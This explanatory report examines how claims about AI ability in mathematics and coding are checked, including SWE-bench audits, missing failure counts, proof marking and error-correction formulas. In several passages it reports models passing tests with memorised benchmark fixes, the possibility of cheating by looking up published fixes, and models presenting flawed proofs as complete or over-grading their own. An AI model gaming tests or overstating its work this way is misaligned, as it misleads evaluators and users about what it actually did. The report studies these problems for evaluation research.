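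One map that has a constant determinant and sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Such a map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two. A reader can check the counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and substituting the two points. It settles the question in three or more dimensions, and the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify.

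When a solution is this easy to check, a program might find one by generating candidates blindly and testing them all, which would demonstrate computing power but reveal little about mathematical skill. But Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found this counterexample. The calculation shows only that the conjecture is false, so the result is good evidence of ability because of his judgement about the search.

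The same issue arises with proofs, because a reliable checker can turn a very unreliable system into a useful one. If a system has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95.

The kernel rejects the failed proofs, so anyone who wants only the theorem can ignore them. But if a user gave the same system an equally hard problem with no checker, it would probably return a wrong answer, and the user would have no way to identify the rare correct one.

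### The missing denominator

Announcements of solved problems often leave out how many problems the system tried. If a company reports ten solutions, its system may have attempted twenty problems or a thousand. If those problems were a random sample from some larger set, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on that set would run from about 27% to 73% for twenty attempts, and from about 0.5% to 1.8% for a thousand. The ten proofs would be identical in both cases, so checking them again would not help estimate the success rate.

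In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions it had announced. Nobody has confirmed the figure, but readers of the ten solutions could not refute it either.

OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 papers covering 372 open problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9% if all 372 count as successes. But OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems attempted, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Many of the others were special cases. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs because of a sign error. None of the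 three proofs had come with Lean code.

An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, but the company's models didn't necessarily get worse, because a success rate depends on which problems are included, just as a maze solver's average depends on the share of large mazes. Anyone can make up open problems. Tao (2026) gives the example of working out the 10^10^10th digit of pi and points out that the vast majority of such problems are not worth anyone's attention. A developer could raise its success rate by adding easy problems or lower it by adding hopeless ones. Solving 9% of a set of problems that specialists care about may well be more impressive than solving 45% of an easier set.

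The reported computing use also leaves out the problems that the system failed to solve. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing power per result as roughly three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very loosely price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed problem used as much as each solved one, the total per result would be about 32 hours, nearly eleven times as much. The average may not apply to the most striking result, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, because OpenAI said that this result did not come from the standard procedure.

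OpenAI describes a simpler human contribution than Alpöge does. The company said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). That makes the release closer to a test of a system working alone, although OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

### Lists fixed by a rule

One way to avoid counting only successes is to choose problems by a rule unrelated to whether AI can solve them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and eight times the previous record for a full year.

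With a fixed list, nobody can leave out the failures, and the 68 unresolved problems count as much as the 32 resolved ones. The list also provides a baseline from the years before AI, which a company's own announcement doesn't, and it allows a comparison of the kinds of results AI and humans produce. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release. These figures don't support critics' suggestion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which may be easier to find than general proofs.

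The ranking rule still matters. A solved problem attracts new papers, so a ranking by mentions is neutral only if the counting stops before the solutions appear. ProofAtlas instead uses language models to judge which of two problems is more important. It fixes each edition's ranking at publication, so later successes can't change it. OpenAI's results included apparent proofs of 90 of ProofAtlas's top 500 problems. However, the models judging importance include OpenAI's own, and they may share blind spots with the models that attempt the problems.

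Djbinder's count also divides by the number of problems, but supporting a capability claim requires the number of attempts. Several companies may have tried the same problem hundreds of times with different models before one of them succeeded, and many of the 68 unresolved problems may have had no serious attempt. The count covers the whole field, including mathematicians who worked with AI, so it isn't any single model's success rate. It is strong evidence that AI has changed what mathematicians can prove, but it doesn't show what one attempt costs or how likely it is to work.

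Benchmarks of unsolved problems could fill part of this gap by giving named models the same problems under the same conditions. Epoch AI, a research group, has built FrontierMath: Open Problems from unsolved research problems that mathematicians would find meaningful. Left to Solve, a public project, lists 57,410 open problems, invites anyone to set an AI agent to work on them, and uses a proof checker to determine which solutions count. It also publishes the unsuccessful attempts that people submit, which makes it one of the few places where failures are visible. But agents run on their owners' machines, so owners can leave attempts unreported. Only 1,939 of the problems, about 3%, have a formal statement in Lean so far.

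Unsolved problems, like any new test items, stop being fresh once someone publishes the solutions. Tao warns that good open problems could become scarce, even though the supply of bad ones is endless.

### How far one success reaches

A single verified proof shows that the system could produce the result with the help and computing power it had, which refutes any claim that this was impossible. It is also better evidence than one right answer on a multiple-choice test, because no system could write 17 million lines of valid proof by luck. A proof that long contains many smaller successes, since each intermediate theorem also had to pass the kernel's checks. But the files contain only the steps that worked, so they can't be used to calculate how often the system's attempts succeeded.

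One machine-checked result is weak evidence that the system is reliable. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one success in one attempt gives a 95% lower confidence limit of 5% on the success rate. Ten successes in ten attempts on randomly chosen problems would raise that limit to about 74%. Famous theorems are poorly suited to this test because there are few of them and they aren't chosen at random.

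Evidence of broad ability has to come from many results in different fields. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by one man, Paul Erdős. By October, Leech and colleagues could describe results across most broad areas of mathematics. Those results support a claim about AI's ability in mathematics in general, at least for problems that someone can state precisely.

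A machine-checked result is much weaker evidence of what a system can do outside mathematics, partly because checkers as good as Lean's are rare. They exist where an exact specification defines success. A computer can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and it can check a formal proof that a program meets its specification. Ordinary software tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and proofs written in prose still need a person or another model to judge them. Nothing comparable exists for business advice or a history essay, or even for whether a theorem was worth proving. Many jobs can be checked only in part. A program can check the arithmetic on a tax form, for example, but not whether the taxpayer was right to claim a spare bedroom as an office.

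## How reliable are software tests as a check on AI-written code?

Computers can test software automatically but not completely, so software is harder to verify than a formal proof but easier than work that only people can judge. The best-studied example is SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs and feature requests from real software projects. Its tests sometimes accept wrong code and sometimes reject correct code.

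### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Each SWE-bench item starts from an issue, a bug report or request posted about an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project's developers later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the people in charge of a project can accept, or "merge". SWE-bench gives an AI system the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. The system writes its own changes, known as a patch, without seeing the tests used to grade them.

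One group of tests fails on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. A second group, called regression tests, passes both before and after the developers' fix and checks that a patch hasn't broken anything else. A system gets credit for an item only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

A pass therefore shows that the patched program did what the tests required on the inputs they used. But the developers wrote most of the first group to confirm that their own fix worked, and had no reason to allow for other fixes. Their tests can miss mistakes that the developers didn't make, or require details that they happened to choose. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A date field crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, month or day. The issue requires only that the crash stop,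 but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Many of the tasks had problems of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* adds that the software environments were sometimes so hard to set up that valid patches failed. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of progress in AI coding.

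### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for something that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

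One of the overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool for analysing Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show the data types that programmers have declared. The developers' fix added a function named get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before the tests check its diagrams.

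A single pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one function. The SWE-bench description covers only one of them, a missing root of an equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, not counting any flawed tasks among those o3 solved easily. That is already above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

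Aggarwal and Hu extended the search to all 500 tasks. They gave two language models the issue and the tests for each task, and flagged the task if both models predicted that its tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. They flagged 23% of the tasks. Among tasks whose quality was already known from earlier reviews and results, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

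The higher of the two SWE-bench scores that Paul compared, 93.9%, was on SWE-bench Verified. A system with that score must have passed more than 50 of OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%.

### Fixes recalled from memory

OpenAI had already noticed something similar with GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and remembering the developers' change allowed it to pass an unfair test.

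OpenAI tested whether other models had also memorized material from the tasks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 could see the developers' fix and had 15 turns to elicit it, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the developers had added. Claude quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini supplied details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID.

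The probe shows that models from three companies had seen some of the tasks during training. OpenAI gave examples rather than a count, so the results don't show how many points memory added to any model's score. Memory distorts scores especially when the tests are too strict, because a model that remembers the name get_annotation can pass where a better programmer would fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

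### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks and gives systems a written list of requirements as well as a description of the problem. Its public part contains 731 tasks from 11 projects. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, and explained why in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task inside the project's code and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all 731. In the other, five software engineers looked at each task, and the review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could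 have missed faults in the other 445.

### How systems passed broken tasks

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 70%, but the best model had reached 80.3%, passing 587 of 731 tasks. By the lower count, 200 tasks were broken and 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks even if it solved every sound one. By the higher count, it must have passed at least 105 of 249 broken tasks.

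Some of these passes probably came from weak tests. OpenAI also counted a task as broken if its tests checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. The review by agents put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks) there. Even if the best model passed all of these tasks, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or at least 36 by the engineers' count.

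Lucky guesses could account for more. Models can sometimes guess a missing requirement because they learn from programmers' code, which follows conventions. In Aggarwal and Hu's validation of their judges, four tasks that people had rated as fine were flagged because the tests required details such as an exact error message or the order of a list. Nearly all the leading systems had passed those tasks anyway. Across SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, so an overly strict test makes a pass much less likely but seldom rules it out.

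The third explanation is memorisation. OpenAI's February probe had found some signs of it in SWE-bench Pro, but they were rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have since added footnotes about memorisation to their own scores. Systems with internet access could also cheat by looking up the published fix.

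Outsiders can't work out how much each explanation contributed. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can compare the broken tasks with the ones a given model passed.

### Repairing the benchmark

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version that researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI released in October 2026. The researchers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

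| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 | False fails |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | False fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | False fails |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Mostly false passes |
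| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The 480 repairs are about twice OpenAI's count of broken tasks, but 223 of them changed only grading files. Some scripts, for example, ran a whole project's tests when only a few were relevant. Such a task may have needed tidying but never produced a wrong result.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that an earlier audit had flagged. If the tests required something missing from the instructions, the engineers added it to the instructions and did not change the tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, then had to solve the task from the new text. In one task, systems had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the original instructions led systems to report "Sample.app", and no system tested had passed. After the engineers added an instruction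 to drop ".app", all five systems tested passed.

The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in the company's Claude Code software, now solves 99.4% of the tasks. Many failures on the old version evidently came from flaws in the benchmark. But the new instructions also make the tasks somewhat easier, because systems no longer have to guess what the developers intended.

The repairs did less to prevent false passes. A second engineer's solution shows only that correct work can pass. Dan and colleagues confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but this check would catch only the weakest tests. They also removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests but added a new check to only one. Some of the 99.4% could therefore be wrong patches that passed the tests.

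### Wrong code that passes

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for such patches in the output of three systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran each project's other tests too, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also had a language model write new tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, and the researchers judged 28.6% of the 77 such patches they inspected to be certainly wrong. They estimate that false passes added 6.2 points to the systems' scores.

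One of the wrong patches was for a bug in sympy. In one mode, the library raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when a user created a point with real ones. The patch made the library skip the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This stopped the false errors, but the library would then accept coordinates that were imaginary, and none of the benchmark's tests included any.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, then write new tests to catch any that passed the original tests. The top 30 systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were too strict, and the researchers had to correct them. If they had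 left those tasks out, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%.

Even for a specific patch, it can be hard to tell whether the patch is wrong or the test is too strict. One issue is a request to change how Django passes a password to a database program. Twenty-five patches pass the password along as it is, which works if the password is text but fails if someone has entered it as a number. The developers' fix converts it to text first. Yu and colleagues count the 25 patches as wrong, but the issue doesn't mention numerical passwords, so a reviewer could also argue that the new test is too strict. Issues are informal messages between people who know the project, and they often don't specify what counts as correct.

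False passes and false fails partly cancel out in a total score, so a system's score can be about right even if the tests misjudged many individual patches. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the top systems' scores by an average of 14.6 points. Aggarwal and Hu instead loosened the tests on flagged tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would raise each system's score by 7 to 12 points. This is an upper limit, because loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When the researchers had a model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

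### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, can also reject a patch that passes every test. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how maintainers judged AI-written patches. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

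The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of how strict or inconsistent the reviews were, and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

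Some of those rejected patches were false passes that failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, so the maintainers were partly measuring something different from the tests. A user who only wants the bug fixed would count these working patches as successes, but a maintainer who has to look after the code for years might not.

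The adjustment is also uncertain, because it is based on only 47 patches. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the model with 34% of its patches accepted could have an adjusted rate from 42% to 62%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

METR warned against reading the gap as a fixed limit on what the models could do. Human developers usually revise their work after a review, but the models had only one attempt, and better prompting might have solved many of the style problems. The models were also fairly old; the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

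Some evidence suggests that newer models still struggle to meet maintainers' standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that grades patches against merging criteria that experienced maintainers helped develop. A patch that misses an essential criterion scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells its own coding agent. The benchmark's tasks are also larger than those in METR's study, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the score is far below the 99.4% that the earlier Opus 5 achieved on the repaired SWE-bench Pro.

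### Why estimates of false fails differ

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues. They found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the tasks it audited were flawed, although the two results seem to conflict.

One reason is that the two groups looked at different tasks. OpenAI reviewed tasks from across the benchmark that were hard for o3. METR didn't choose its 27 issues at random, and they came from three projects, none of which was pylint, sympy or Django. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

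OpenAI's engineers and METR's maintainers also asked different questions. The engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct patch, while the maintainers judged whether it had rejected a good one. If the tests for a task are too strict but the model's patch is wrong anyway, OpenAI's audit counts the task as flawed, and METR's counts the rejection as correct.

The share of failed patches that are actually correct also depends on how strong the system is. Suppose a benchmark has 200 equally hard tasks, 40 with tests that reject every patch and 160 with perfect tests. A system that writes correct patches half the time fails 80 of the tasks with perfect tests and all 40 of the others. Of its 120 failed patches, 20, or 17%, are correct. A system that is right 95% of the time fails 8 of the tasks with perfect tests and the same 40 others. Of its 48 failed patches, 38, or 79%, are correct.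 The tests wrongly reject a fifth of each system's correct patches, but as systems improve, these wrong rejections make up a larger share of their failures.

Aggarwal and Hu's results fit this pattern. Their judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved. The older models METR studied still failed many tasks through their own mistakes, whereas OpenAI was examining the failures that remained near the top of the scale.

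### Correcting a score for the checker's mistakes

If evaluators know how often a checker makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the score. Suppose the tests pass 90% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. If a system gets 50 of 100 tasks right, 45 of its correct patches will pass, along with 15 of its wrong ones, and its score will be 60%. Working backwards from the score gives the true success rate:

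true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

= (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50.

The true-pass rate is the share of correct work that passes. Rogan and Gladen devised this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and epidemiologists have used it since. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same correction for language models that grade other models' answers. METR's division by 0.68 is the special case in which reviewers reject some good work but never accept bad work.

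Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same error rates as this example. They show that the raw score is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. At 75% the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Raw scores also understate the differences between systems. If one system scores 60% and another 66%, their true rates are 50% and 60%, so the real gap is 10 points, not 6.

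The correction makes the result less precise. With 500 independent tasks, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, and dividing by 0.60 increases this to 7.2. That assumes evaluators know the checker's error rates exactly, but they normally have to estimate them by having people check a sample of the work. By Lee and colleagues' formula, estimating the true rate in this example to within 5 points would take about 640 human-checked patches, half correct and half wrong, even with unlimited test tasks. A small mistake in the error rates can also change the result noticeably. If the tests really passed 40% of wrong patches instead of 30%, the true rate would be 40%.

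Error rates from one set of tasks and systems may not suit another. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by the company Datacurve, which drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and used a language model to judge patches from ten model configurations. According to the audit, the benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. Applying these rates to the top score of 80.3% gives

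(0.803 − 0.085) / (0.76 − 0.085) ≈ 1.06,

a success rate of 106%. The rates can't be right for that model on the full set of tasks. Thirty tasks may have been too few, the judge may have made mistakes, or the top model may have been better than the others at guessing or remembering what the tests wanted.

Better tests would make the correction less important. Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, has 113 original tasks. Epoch AI describes its tests as hand-written to check what a program does rather than how a particular fix works. In the same audit, the tests accepted 0.3% of wrong patches and rejected 1.1% of correct ones. At those rates, the correction would move a score of 60% by only half a point. So far, however, the error rates come from the company that made the benchmark.

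## What does checking the process add to checking the answer?

Software tests and answer keys check only a system's result, while a process check examines how the system reached it. A system can pass the first kind of check and fail the second, because a wrong method often gives right answers. Someone who knows the method can predict where it will start giving wrong ones.

### A shortcut that passes the test

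A system that adds two-digit numbers one column at a time but never carries a 1 from the units to the tens would get 23 + 34 and 41 + 52 right. For 27 + 35, it would add 7 and 5, write down the 2, drop the 1, and answer 52 instead of 62. It would score 100% on a worksheet for children who haven't learned to carry, but about 55% on random pairs of two-digit numbers, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to 9 or less.

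A few random questions would expose this shortcut without anyone looking at the method. Process evidence is more valuable when testing can't cover enough cases. Suppose an evaluator could establish that a system adds numbers of any length column by column, follows the same rule in every column, and passes each carry on correctly. Each column contains two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, so a system that got all 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases right would add numbers of any length correctly. Wu and colleagues proved that an evaluator who doesn't know the method could ask millions of questions and still miss a block of failures.

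Nobody can yet establish this much about how a large language model works in general. Researchers have several weaker checks, most of which still rely on the model's outputs.

### Marking the whole proof

Fodor complained that nobody grades the reasoning on FrontierMath. The obvious remedy is for experts to read it. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models four times on each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a school competition that requires full proofs. The four judges had all been on their country's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two judges independently marked each solution out of seven.

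Leading models already roughly matched top human competitors on contests that mark only the answer. On the USAMO, which grades full proofs, the best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven models averaged 2 or less. The most common fault was bad logic, and models often dismissed a crucial step as trivial. They also noticed patterns in small cases and asserted without proof that the patterns always held, which can still produce the right number in an answer-only contest. Yet they nearly always presented their solutions as complete.

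The USAMO problems are harder than those in the answer-only contests, so marking the reasoning does not explain the whole gap. The results are also out of date. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report later results from MathArena, their platform for testing models on mathematics. The table compares scores on final-answer problems with scores on proofs in the 2026 USAMO.

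| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 3.5 points on answers but lost to it by almost 21 on proofs. With only six problems, each proof is worth a sixth of the total, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn that contests this small can't reliably rank models. Still, a reader who saw only the answer scores would not have guessed that Claude Opus 4.6 would earn less than half the marks for its proofs. Marking GPT-5.5's proofs revealed no such weakness.

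The same has since happened at the IMO. In July 2026, GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had earned full marks. Both had submitted solutions to the organisers for grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks.

Expert marks are only as reliable as the marking procedure. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes AI company representatives walking around a closing party with laptops, asking coordinators, the olympiad's official markers, to mark scripts on the spot. Official marks, by contrast, depend on confidential marking schemes and on discussion among coordinators to keep the marks consistent.

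### Using models as markers

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it, at first with poor results. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini mark its own USAMO solutions, it gave them an average of 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9.

For the 2026 contest, Dekoninck and colleagues used three models as a jury, gave them detailed marking schemes, and generally took the lowest mark. The jury gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 46.4%, close to the final human mark of 47.0%, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would have given them 66.1%. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because the human reviewers could read the jury's explanations and, for two geometry problems, assumed that the jury had found every fault.

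For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. They matched each error to a deduction in the marking scheme and produced 48 flawed solutions. They measured agreement between graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Two human experts scored 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 with the experts, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without those, the best model scored 0.53. Errors planted in otherwise sound proofs may be harder to spot than the mistakes models make on their own, which could explain why these results look worse than the jury's.

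Dekoninck and colleagues also detect bluffing without marking any mathematics. Their BrokenArXiv benchmark has models try to prove claims that recent papers have refuted, so any claimed proof must be wrong. On the August 2026 version, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. It identified the claim as false 77 times and admitted that it couldn't prove it the other 91 times. A model that always gave up would get two thirds of the marks, so a good score mainly shows that a model rarely bluffs and is weaker evidence of its mathematical ability.

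### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people depend on an assumption about how people go wrong. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so an examiner can ask for the definition and infer the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, formalise this assumption. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct one. A small set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

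f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies that f = f*.

People who answer the keystone questions correctly must have the concept. The same inference works for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. A model that can misunderstand a concept in other ways might answer every keystone question correctly and still lack the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

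To look for it, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. Their reported failure rate for classifying examples was 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1, so they got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

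The argument assumes that people would do better, which is less certain than it needs to be. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium, a basic concept in game theory, but fail to find one. Mancoridis and colleagues answer this worry with examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, rather than with scores from people. The models they tested are also old now, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models. But the theoretical point doesn't depend on those rates, because an exam that works for people because of how people misunderstand things still needs separate validation for models.

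### Changing the intermediate steps

A system can fail a long task because it can't do the final step or because it made a mistake earlier. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by experiment. They broke ten tasks involving images and video into 46 smaller ones, wrote more than 33,000 questions, and mapped which steps depended on which. They then tested 12 models on the later steps, with prompts that contained correct answers to the earlier steps, wrong answers, or none.

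On steps that needed higher-level reasoning, the models' average accuracy was 41% without help and 72% when they were given correct answers to the earlier steps, so more than half of the errors came from earlier mistakes. On spatial steps, accuracy rose only from 56% to 67%, so most of the errors remained even with correct earlier answers. Scoring only the unaided answers would have made reasoning look like the models' weakest area.

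The same experiment can measure how much a single step matters. Hu and colleagues calculate the share of failures that disappear when they supply that step alone:

S = (accuracy with the step − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

In one six-step task, supplying the second step raised final accuracy from 27% to 65%. This gives S = 0.38/0.73 ≈ 0.52, so about half of the failures disappeared. Accuracy was lowest on the fifth step when the steps were tested separately, but the final answer depended much more on the second, so someone who looked only for the weakest step would have tried to fix the wrong one.

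Giving the models wrong answers to earlier steps lowered accuracy on perception and spatial steps for all 12 models, but raised it on reasoning steps for 10 of them. Perhaps the models benefited from seeing the task divided into steps, even with false answers. If so, this may also explain part of the gain from correct answers. The correct answers also sometimes came with boxes or paths drawn on the image, while the wrong ones were text only.

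The researchers also define the steps. If giving the model a step improves its final answer, the information was useful, but the model may not normally work through that step at all.

### Testing for the underlying rule

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets before Isaac Newton explained their motion. A model might also make excellent predictions without learning the rule behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this by training a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

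They then gave it extra training on a related task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. If the transformer had learned the law, it should have picked up the new task easily. Instead, its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described those predictions, five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend on nothing but cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

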